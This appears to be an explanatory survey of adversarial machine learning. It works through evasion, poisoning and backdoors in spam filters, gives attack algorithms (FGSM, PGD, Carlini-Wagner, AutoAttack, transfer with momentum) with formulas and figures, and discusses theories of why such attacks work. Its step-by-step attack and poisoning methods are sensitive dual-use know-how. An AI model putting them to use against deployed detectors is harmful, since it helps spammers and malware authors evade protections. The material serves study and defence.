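# Adversarial attacks on AI classifiers, and what changes when the models keep learning

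## What is an adversarial attack, and what can the attacker know and do?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the best-known kind, the attacker takes an input that the model handles correctly, such as a photograph of a robin, and alters it so slightly that a person still sees the same robin but the model labels it as something else. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. They have built such examples for image recognition, speech transcription, malware detection, spam filtering and other uses, and most of that work assumes that the model stops learning once it is released. Many models in real use keep learning. A spam filter, for example, may keep adjusting to the mail it receives, including mail from spammers, who can then influence how the filter changes. Continued learning could help the attacker, who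 gains a way to change the model, or the defender, who can correct mistakes sooner. The outcome depends largely on what the attacker knows and has access to.

### Inside a spam filter

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A simple spam filter, for example, turns each email into a list of numbers, one for every word in its vocabulary. The number is 1 if the word appears in the email and 0 if it does not. Each word also has a weight, a number that the filter learned from past mail. Suppose the weights are 2.3 for "free", 1.6 for "prize", −1.8 for "meeting" and −3.0 for "thesis". The filter scores an email by adding up the weights of the words present, plus a constant (here −1.0), and sends it to the spam folder if the score is above zero. An email with "free" and "prize" in it, and otherwise only words of zero weight, scores 2.3 + 1.6 − 1.0 = 2.9, so it goes to the spam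 folder. In symbols, the score is $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the email's list of numbers, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is the constant.

Training sets the weights using a loss, a number that measures how wrong the filter is on a message whose true label is known. One common loss for a spam message with score $s$ is $\ln(1 + e^{-s})$. It is about 0.05 when the score is 2.9 and about 2.95 when the score is −2.9, so the loss is far larger for a confident mistake than for a confident right answer. To reduce the average loss, the training program computes a gradient, which is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The program moves every weight a small step against its slope, then repeats the process.

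An attacker can use the same tool, but hold the weights fixed and compute how the score changes with the email. For this filter, the gradient of the score is the list of weights, whatever the email contains, so the best word to add is the one with the most negative weight. A deep neural network, the usual classifier for images, passes its input through many layers of weighted sums with a non-linear step after each. It produces one score per category and picks the category with the highest score. The gradients of these scores vary with the input, but anyone who has the weights can still compute them.

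### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

A spammer who wants the "free prize" email delivered can change either the email or the filter. Changing the email is called evasion. The spammer adds the word "thesis" at the bottom, which lowers the score from 2.9 to −0.1, and the message goes through without any change to the filter's weights.

Poisoning changes the model's weights by tampering with the data or feedback it learns from. If the filter learns from users' reports, the spammer can open a few hundred accounts and mark "free prize" emails as legitimate until the weight of "prize" falls. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears. The spammer might teach the filter that any message containing a certain odd string of characters is legitimate. The filter would work normally on all other messages, so its maker could test it for weeks without noticing.

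Attacks also differ in the error the attacker wants to cause. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, such as labeling a picture of a robin as a toaster or a goldfish. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a wrong answer the attacker chose in advance, which is harder. The distinction doesn't matter for a spam filter, which has only two categories and so only one possible wrong answer for each message. "Targeted" also has a second meaning, which causes some confusion, because "targeted poisoning" usually means poisoning that spoils the model's answers on a few chosen inputs. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) separate the two meanings by treating which inputs the attacker wants to affect and which error the attacker wants to cause as different questions.

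### How large a change counts

Replacing a photograph of a robin with one of a toaster would not count as fooling the model, so researchers set a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. They write the adversarial example as $x + \delta$, where $x$ is the original and $\delta$ is the change, and require that the size of $\delta$ be at most $\epsilon$ (epsilon). Two measures of size are standard for images. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and the adversarial example, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

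Computers usually store each pixel as three colour values, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide these by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range, so a value of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Most people would not notice. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), an image classifier recognised a robin with 98.23% confidence, but a change of at most 4/255 per value, half that budget, made it name a different category.

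The choice of norm affects which changes the attacker can make. A small image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If the attacker shifts all of them by 8/255, the L2 size of the change is about 1.74. An L2 budget of 1.74 would also let the attacker move three colour values from minimum to maximum and leave the rest alone. That change looks quite different, and an L-infinity budget of 8/255 forbids it. Neither norm measures what people notice. In *SoK*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) treat all such measures as stand-ins for a human inspector, used because nobody has a good mathematical model of one.

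The budget takes other forms outside images. A spammer might be limited to adding twenty words, as long as the message still sells the product. Someone hiding malware in a PDF can add material to the file fairly easily but cannot remove much without breaking it.

The experiments often report two scores. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. If a model classifies 95 of 100 images correctly and an attack on those 95 makes the model misclassify 60, the attack success rate is 63% and the robust accuracy is 35%. Both scores are hard to interpret without knowing the attack and budget, because a weak attack can make even a vulnerable model look robust.

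### Threat models

Whether a classifier can be called secure depends on the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The usual reference is the taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2 E2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and by the type of AI system and the stage of its life cycle.

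Researchers sort attackers' goals by the kind of damage. An integrity violation makes the model give answers that suit the attacker, such as letting spam into the inbox. An availability attack makes the model useless to others, for instance by training a spam filter to block so much legitimate mail that people switch it off. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model itself. Evasion is an integrity violation, while poisoning can violate integrity or availability.

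For capability the taxonomy has six entries, one of which, the label limit, is really a restriction.

| Capability | What it means for a spammer | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Test-data control | Choosing the wording of an email | Evasion; setting off a backdoor |
| Training-data control | Getting emails into the filter's training set | Poisoning; planting a backdoor |
| Label limit | Having no say in whether those emails count as spam | Poisoning with correctly labelled data |
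| Model control | Altering the weights directly | Model poisoning |
| Source-code control | Tampering with a library that the training program uses | Backdoors |
| Query access | Sending test emails and seeing where they land | Evasion without inside knowledge |

Attackers fall into three categories according to what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and so can compute gradients. A grey-box attacker knows some facts about the model, perhaps its design or the sort of data it learned from. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Researchers define these terms differently. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "white-box" for full knowledge, including the training data, and would call an attacker who has the weights but not the data grey-box. Guo and colleagues require only knowledge of the model's design and weights, which is a more useful definition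 for evasion because computing gradients requires nothing else.

"Black-box" also overstates the attacker's ignorance. Biggio and Roli note that anyone attacking a classifier of animal photographs knows that the inputs are pixels and that the training data were pictures of animals. An attacker without this kind of knowledge can waste a lot of effort, for example by padding a malicious program with code that never runs, which does nothing against a detector that monitors programs as they run. A black-box attacker may also train a surrogate, their own stand-in for the target model, and hope that adversarial examples made on it transfer, meaning that they also fool the target.

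### Early history

The field dates back to at least 2004, though many accounts put its start in 2014, a mistake that Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in a twenty-year survey also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, still find in recent papers. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows the filter completely. Their standard filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages; once the spammer could add up to twenty words per message, it missed all 481. A filter that anticipated the spammer's best move brought the misses back to 93. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, soon objected that perfect knowledge was unrealistic and studied how a spammer could learn about the filter. In 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (posted online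 in 2017), used gradients to evade detectors of malicious PDF files, including non-linear ones. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector, and the attack worked nearly as well when it was designed using a surrogate detector trained on only 100 files. The same year Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the weakness in deep networks for image recognition and coined the term "adversarial examples". On some image collections people could not tell the altered pictures from the originals, and, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) recounts, the same altered picture often fooled networks with a different design or different training data. That last finding made the problem look general and brought in the image-recognition researchers who have dominated the field since.

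### What happens to a model after release

Developers update a classifier because the data it receives keep changing. This is called concept drift, which *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, defines as a change over time in the joint probability of inputs and labels, $P_t(X, y) = P_t(X) \times P_t(y \mid X)$. For a spam filter, the first factor describes what kinds of mail arrive at time $t$, and the second how likely a given message is to be spam. A flood of shop newsletters in December changes the first factor but may not change the second, in which case it is virtual drift. If users tire of the newsletters and start to count them as spam, the second factor changes, which is real drift. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) notes that only real drift moves the correct boundary between the categories. Virtual drift can still hurt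 a model by sending it more of the kinds of messages it already classified poorly. According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), some authors use "concept drift" only for real drift and call virtual drift "data drift".

Spammers cause drift on purpose. When enough of them add "thesis" to their emails, the word stops being a sign of honest mail, and a filter that still counts it as one is out of date. This is called adversarial drift. Dalvi and colleagues argued that the ordinary methods for following drift do not cover it, because they allow for data that changes over time but not for data that changes in response to the classifier. In their simulation of repeated rounds, the filter stopped counting the words that spammers were adding as signs of honest mail, so the spammers dropped them. The filter then began counting those words again, and the spammers went back to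 using them. The filter's performance kept swinging between two levels.

How quickly a model adapts to drift depends on how its maker runs it after release. "Continuous learning" can refer to several arrangements, which expose the model to attackers in different ways. The maker of a frozen model trains it once and does not change it after release. An attacker who cannot reach the stored weights can then only attempt evasion, although the effects of any poison in the original training data remain.

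Other makers retrain at intervals. They collect a month of mail, label it, train a new version, test it and swap it in. Detectors that watch industrial plants for cyberattacks often work this way, according to Vassilev and colleagues, because a plant's normal readings change over time. Retraining at intervals gives the maker time to check for poisoned data before releasing the new version.

Online learning removes most of that delay because the model updates after every new item or small batch. It typically uses the rule $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t; x_t, y_t)$, which moves the current weights $w_t$ a small step of size $\eta$ against the gradient of the loss $L$ on the newest message $x_t$ and its label $y_t$. One message shifts the weights only slightly, but the change takes effect before the filter classifies the next message.

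In research, continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks or kinds of data while trying to keep what it learned before. A filter might learn to catch advertising, then phishing, then fake invoices. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) treats the arrival of such new categories as a special case of drift. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on invoices overwrites the weights the filter used to catch phishing. Preventing it requires choosing which old knowledge to protect.

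The NIST taxonomy, like most of the literature, separates a training stage, when poisoning happens, from a deployment stage, when evasion happens. This separation is accurate for a frozen model, but the stages overlap for a filter that trains on the mail it receives. A spammer with only an email account then has both test-data control and some training-data control, because each message can be an attempt at evasion and also become training data. The label limit may still hold, since users or the filter itself usually decide what counts as spam.

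## How does an attacker who has the model compute an adversarial example?

For an attacker with the model's gradients, finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the untargeted version as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y),$$

where $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights and $L$ the loss. Among all the changes $\delta$ that the budget allows, the attacker wants the one that makes the model most wrong. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss for the label they want the model to give. Nobody can solve the problem exactly for a large network, because the loss rises and falls irregularly as the input changes. The standard attacks are different ways of getting close.

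### A linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the attacker can find the best change exactly with simple arithmetic. Suppose a classifier takes 1,000 numbers as input, every weight is +0.02 or −0.02, and it gives a certain input a score of 0.6, which makes it positive. The attacker may change each number by up to 0.05. A change $\delta$ moves the score by $w \cdot \delta$, which is a sum of 1,000 terms, one for each number, so the attacker can choose each number's change independently. They lower the numbers with positive weights by 0.05 and raise those with negative weights by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, so together they lower it by 1.0, to −0.4, and the classifier gives the wrong answer. Any change above 0.03 per number would have been enough.

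Random changes of the same size barely affect the score. Each one still moves it by 0.001, but about half move it up and half down, so they mostly cancel. The typical total change is $\sqrt{1000} \times 0.001$, or about 0.03, which leaves the score close to 0.6. Someone who tested this classifier with random noise would conclude that it was very stable.

In general, if there are $n$ inputs and the average size of a weight is $m$, the signed change moves the score by $\epsilon m n$ and random signs move it by roughly $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The attacker's change therefore moves the score about $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as noise does. This ratio is 32 for this classifier, 55 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and over 500 for one of 299 by 299.

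*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports an experiment with a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier made errors on 1.6% of the original images, and on 99% after a signed change of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change was easy to see, but people could still read the digits.

### The fast gradient sign method

The loss of a deep network is not linear, but over a short enough distance it is close to a straight slope:

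$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g \cdot \delta, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

The first term does not depend on $\delta$. The second is the sum of $g_i \delta_i$ over all the numbers in the input, which is the linear problem again with slopes in place of weights. The best choice for each number is to move it by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its slope, which gives

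$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(g).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in the same 2014 paper. It takes one pass through the network to compute the loss and one pass back to compute the gradient. Only the sign of each slope matters, because an L-infinity budget lets every number change by up to the same amount. With an L2 budget, the best change is $\epsilon g / \|g\|_2$, which changes the numbers with steep slopes more.

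FGSM worked well on the networks of its time. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images at a budget of 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, another network misclassified 87.15% at a budget of 0.1.

FGSM is much weaker when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tested it on a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, using randomly chosen target categories and whatever perturbation size worked best. FGSM reached the target for 2% of the images, while a version that took many small steps reached it for 99%.

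### Projected gradient descent

Small steps help because the slopes change as the input moves. FGSM commits the whole budget on the basis of the slopes at the starting point, whereas projected gradient descent, or PGD, computes them afresh after each step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves the input to the nearest point within the budget. For an L-infinity budget, the projection clips each number to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. For an L2 budget, it shrinks any change longer than $\epsilon$ to length $\epsilon$. The attacker also keeps every number in the valid range for an image.

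With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, the settings Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, a colour value of 120 can move anywhere between 112 and 128. The attacker usually begins at a random point inside the budget, so the value might start at 123. If its slope is positive, the next two steps take it to 125 and 127. A third step would take it to 129, but the projection brings it back to 128. By then the other 3,071 values have moved too, and the slope for this one may have turned negative. If so, the next step takes it down to 126. FGSM would have moved the value from 120 to either 112 or 128 in a single step.

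The extra steps find adversarial examples that FGSM misses, particularly on networks hardened by training on adversarial examples. A hardened CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Trying several random starting points also helps. On a hardened digit network, robust accuracy under 100-step PGD was 91.8% with one starting point and 89.3% with the best of twenty.

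An attack that follows the gradient could easily get stuck at a local maximum where the loss is still low. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a point with much higher loss. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD also withstands other attacks that use only gradients.

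### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD take the budget as given. Carlini and Wagner turned the question round and looked for the smallest change that makes the model give a chosen answer. "The model answers $t$" is hard to use as a condition in an optimisation, since it is simply true or false and has no slope to follow. They replaced it with a penalty and minimised

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t, \; -\kappa\right).$$

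$Z(x')_i$ is the logit for category $i$, the network's raw score before conversion to a probability. When $\kappa$ is zero, $f$ measures how far the target category's score trails the leading one, and it reaches zero when the target catches up. With a larger $\kappa$, the search continues until the target leads by that margin, so the network misclassifies the input more confidently.

The constant $c$ sets how heavily the attack penalises failing to reach the target. On the digit images, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, because the objective was lowest when the image was left alone. With $c$ above 1, it always succeeded but changed the images more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore repeated the search with different values of $c$ to find the smallest that worked. They also kept pixel values in range without clipping by writing the altered image as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)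 + 1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any $w$, and optimising over $w$.

Of the seven penalties compared, the worst was the cross-entropy loss, which is the usual loss for training classifiers and the one earlier attacks had used most. Attacks using it needed changes about three times as large as those using the best penalty. The slope of the cross-entropy loss is tiny near the original image and grows steeply further out, so no single value of $c$ suits the whole search.

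The method is slower than FGSM, though no attack took more than a few minutes. With random targets on ImageNet, its L-infinity version succeeded on every image with an average budget of 0.006, or about one and a half of the 255 steps in a colour value.

Carlini and Wagner built the attack to test a defence called defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and their attack succeeded every time. The defence had made the network's logits about a hundred times larger, so the probability of its chosen category was practically 1 and the gradient was so small that the computer rounded it to zero. This stopped attacks that relied on that gradient, but the adversarial examples still existed, and an attack that used the logits directly found them. Researchers call this way of hiding the gradient without removing the adversarial examples gradient masking.

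### Why AutoAttack combines several attacks

Masking can arise by accident, and different attacks fail on different models. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore packaged four attacks into one test, AutoAttack, which counts an image as broken if any of the four breaks it. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They start with steps of $2\epsilon$, halve them when progress stalls and then resume from the best point so far. One of the two uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio, whose basic form is

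$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

The numerator is the correct category's logit minus the highest logit of any other category, and the denominator is the highest logit minus the third-highest. If a defence multiplies all the logits by a hundred, the hundred cancels, so the scaling that made distillation look secure has no effect.

The scores below are for two defended CIFAR-10 models at a budget of about 8/255. Model A classified 93.52% of unaltered images correctly and model B 79.28%.

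| Attack | How it searches | Robust accuracy, model A | Robust accuracy, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | Follows the gradient of the usual loss | 89.48% | 39.99% |
| PGD, logit-ratio loss | Follows a gradient that rescaling cannot hide | 0.00% | 32.34% |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that works | 0.00% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, without gradients | 35.82% | 20.44% |
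| All four | Counts an image as broken if any attack succeeds | 0.00% | 18.50% |

Model A has no robustness, but it would look nearly immune if tested with the first attack alone. On model B, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the attack that doesn't use gradients did best. Model B's accuracy against all the attacks combined is lower than its accuracy against any single attack because the attacks succeeded on different images.

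Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended models that used no randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them.

These results support Mądry's conjecture about gradient attacks fairly well, at least for networks without masking. On a hardened CIFAR-10 network from his group, PGD with cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 44.75%, and adding the other attacks only lowered it to 44.04%. On the group's digit network, however, some adversarial examples were easier to find without the gradient. Square Attack, which doesn't use it, lowered robust accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for the two versions of PGD.

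AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on robustness, since a better attack may exist. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of testing methods, describes an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It handles losses in which one term has much steeper slopes than another and misdirects the search. An evaluator who knows how a defence works can also write an attack specifically for it, called an adaptive attack.

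### Patches and universal perturbations

The same methods work with other limits on the change. For example, an attacker can limit how many pixels they alter but change each of those by any amount. Carlini and Wagner caused mistakes this way by changing an average of 48 of the 89,401 pixels in an ImageNet photograph.

A patch is a change of this sort confined to one region, such as a sticker on a road sign. The attacker cannot control where the camera will be, so they look for a patch that works on average over many photographs, positions, angles and lighting conditions. In symbols, they maximise $\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}[L(\theta, A(x, p, \tau), y)]$ over the contents of the patch $p$, where $A$ pastes the patch onto image $x$ under conditions $\tau$. People can see a patch, so in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's list of constraints it fits better under inputs that don't look suspicious than under changes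 nobody can detect.

A universal perturbation is a single change $\delta$, within the usual budget, that works on many inputs. The attacker computes it once, by maximising the average loss over a collection of images, and can then add it to any input. The linear classifier shows why this is possible. The change that took 1.0 off one input's score takes 1.0 off every input's score, so it flips every input in the positive category that scores below 1.0. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that in deep networks, too, the direction of the change matters more than the starting point, so a change computed for one image often works on others.

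### Why small changes are enough: many inputs

Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that accurate deep networks have adversarial examples because they consist largely of parts that behave linearly, a design used because it makes networks easier to train. In their account, thousands of tiny changes to the input add up in a deep network much as they do in the linear classifier. Researchers had first suspected that deep networks were too non-linear, or that they had fitted quirks of their training data.

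Several of their experiments fit this account. FGSM assumes that the network is roughly linear, and it worked. Training on randomly altered digits gave a network little protection, with an error rate of 86.2% on FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network without that training. Averaging twelve networks also helped little. The error rate was 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole group, so the weakness was not specific to individual networks. A radial basis function network, which is strongly non-linear and responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern, still misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial examples, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%.

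But this arithmetic holds only if the weights stay the same size as the number of inputs grows. If the weights halved whenever the number of inputs doubled, a signed change would move the score by the same amount as before. Having many inputs is therefore not enough to produce a large change in the score, which also depends on what training does to the weights.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear account more directly by testing its assumption of linearity. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space, and the slopes change at the borders. The path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many regions, whereas it would have stayed inside one if the linear account were literally true. Paths in the FGSM direction also tended to cross more regions than random paths did.

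That rules out the strict version of the account, but a line made of many short pieces can still be nearly straight. Carlini and Wagner found that the logit of the target category rose almost linearly along the path from 1,000 test images to their adversarial versions, with a correlation above 0.9 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both findings fit a looser version, in which networks are linear enough for small effects to add up. The gap between FGSM and PGD on the hardened network, 56.1% against 45.8%, shows roughly how much the bends matter.

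The looser version explains how small effects add up, but it still doesn't explain why training would make a network respond to patterns that people can't see.

### Why small changes are enough: useful patterns that people miss

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the network responds to those patterns because they help it classify. They define a feature $f$ as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two categories labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, that is, if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robust if it still agrees after the attacker has made the worst change the budget allows:

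$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta} \, y f(x + \delta)\right] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary inputs, but an attacker's small changes to the input can make it misleading. Ears and tails are robust features of a cat, while a faint texture spread across the whole picture might be a non-robust one. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears over texture.

Their main experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain real information about the categories. For each CIFAR-10 training photograph, they picked a category at random. If the photograph showed a dog and the random category was cat, they altered the photograph slightly until a normally trained network classified it as a cat, then stored it with the label "cat". To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with the wrong labels. They trained a fresh network on this set alone and tested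 it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

The fresh network scored 63.3%. It should have scored about 10%, the same as guessing, if the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the first network. A network trained on the original data scored 95.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the corresponding scores were 87.9% and 96.6%.

Some visible information about the correct category may have survived in the new labels. A researcher named Goh measured this leakage and found that it was small. A second version of the experiment dealt with it more thoroughly by giving each category one fixed replacement label, so every dog was labeled "cat". A network that learned from what people see in these photographs would call real dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. The fresh network scored 43.7%, so it had learned enough from the invisible alterations to outweigh the visible evidence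 that pointed the other way.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the non-robust features, by building new training images that kept only the features a hardened network responded to. Standard training on those images, with no special defence, produced a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they built the images using an ordinary network instead, the resulting network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Robustness therefore depends partly on the training data. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiment on five collections of medical images and finds useful non-robust features there too.

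This account is more compatible with the linear one than the papers' titles suggest. If the classifier with 1,000 inputs is accurate, and its scores usually lie between −1 and 1, its score is a useful non-robust feature. Each input contributes a little real evidence, the sum predicts the label, and a signed change of 0.05 to each input reverses the prediction. Goodfellow's argument explains how the small changes add up to a reversal, and the argument of Ilyas and colleagues explains why training produced those weights.

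### Objections and newer explanations

The feature account does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing about real photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on this by distinguishing examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that don't. To find out which kind a given attack produces, researchers can repeat the relabelling experiment by altering a training set with the attack, relabelling it, and testing whether a new network trained on it can classify ordinary images.

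Researchers also disagree about what these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares several ways of training a network and argues that non-robust features are useful mainly when training relies on labelled data, so they may be shortcuts that suit one kind of training. The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether the features are real properties of the world that people miss or artefacts of how we collect and process data. Neither objection changes the result that a network trained on non-robust features can classify photographs it has never seen.

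Two recent studies give further evidence that non-robust features matter. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, reversed the usual hardening method to train face-recognition networks away from robust features. The networks stayed accurate and became easier to attack. They also revealed less about the people in the training data. Attempts to reconstruct recognisable faces succeeded 6.5% of the time, down from 84%. Because the researchers deliberately changed how much the networks relied on non-robust features, this is stronger evidence than a correlation between networks that happened to differ. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can also mislead standard networks on unaltered photographs, including some that hardened networks classify correctly.

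A newer explanation is that adversarial examples exploit the way networks store features. The last layer of ResNet-18, a common image network, has to separate 1,000 ImageNet categories using only 512 numbers. A network can represent more features than it has numbers by giving each feature a direction in that space and letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Because of the overlap, activating one feature also slightly activates others, an effect called interference. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that ordinary images keep interference low because they activate few features at once, while an attacker can activate combinations that never occur in natural images. As in the linear argument, many small effects then add up, but here they do so inside the network. For example, if fifty features each overlap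 with "cat" by 0.1, activating each at a strength of 0.2 adds 1.0 to the "cat" reading, even though none of them has anything to do with cats.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) ran three experiments on small artificial networks and on ResNet-18, and concluded that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and might be the main one. On this account, adversarial changes look like noise because they act on many unrelated features at once. They also found that hardening a network reduces superposition, but that doesn't show which of the two accounts is right. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) offers an explanation that relies on both, in which a hardened network stops using non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and less need to overlap them. On artificial data in which the non-robust features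 were known in advance, the network dropped exactly those features.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the region of inputs a network assigns to each category extends in far too many dimensions, so every image lies close to every category. An older result from Goodfellow and his co-authors is consistent with this. They gave a digit network 10,000 images of random noise, and it assigned 98.35% of them to some digit with a probability above one half. The region it classified as digits was much larger than the set of images a person would read as digits.

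The relabelling experiment is the best evidence for choosing between these accounts. Oversized categories or overlapping features could cause errors that have nothing to do with real cats, yet a new network trained on the relabelled images learned to recognise real cats. Interference peculiar to the first network could not have produced this result. Superposition could explain it only if separately trained networks overlap their features in similar ways, which is plausible if they learn similar features from similar data. But Nakkiran's examples show that some attacks succeed without using features that generalise, and overlapping features or oversized categories could account for those attacks.

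## How does an attacker succeed without seeing inside the model?

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights cannot compute its gradients, but can compute gradients on a different model and rely on the attack transferring, which requires no contact with the target. The attacker can also send inputs to the target and learn from its outputs. Some services return a score for every category, while others return only the winning label, which is all a spammer learns when a test email lands in the inbox or the spam folder.

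### Transfer from a surrogate

The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate, runs a white-box attack on it and sends the result to the target. This can work because separately trained networks learn similar features, including non-robust ones. But an attack that fools the surrogate almost every time may still transfer badly. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 16/255 and, in most tests, a ResNet-50 surrogate. FGSM repeated in ten small steps fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of the images but another network, Inception-v3, on only 17.7%. Single-step FGSM fooled the surrogate on 49.2% and Inception-v3 on 32.8%. The ten-step attack had overfitted to details of ResNet-50 that other networks do not share.

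The simplest remedy is momentum. The attacker keeps a running total of past gradients and steps according to the sign of the total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(g_{t+1})\right).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the surrogate's weights, and $\mu$ sets how much of the old total to keep. Suppose $\mu$ is 1 and the scaled slope for one colour value is 0.5, −0.1 and 0.4 over three steps. The running totals are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, so the value rises at every step. Without momentum, it would have dropped at the second. Brief reversals like this are more likely than persistent slopes to be peculiar to the surrogate.

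Input transformations help in a similar way. Before computing each gradient, the attacker randomly resizes the image, pads it or shuffles its blocks, and often averages the gradients from several such versions. Changes that work only at exact pixel positions then mostly cancel out.

| Attack | What it adds | Success on Inception-v3 | Success on ViT | Average, seven unseen networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
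| FGSM | A single step | 32.8% | 11.9% | 28.5% |
| Iterated FGSM | Ten steps | 17.7% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| MI-FGSM | Ten steps with momentum | 37.4% | 14.5% | 34.3% |
| DIM | Momentum, random resizing and padding | 57.1% | 27.5% | 50.9% |
| BSR | Momentum, shuffled and rotated blocks | 90.8% | 54.3% | 84.5% |
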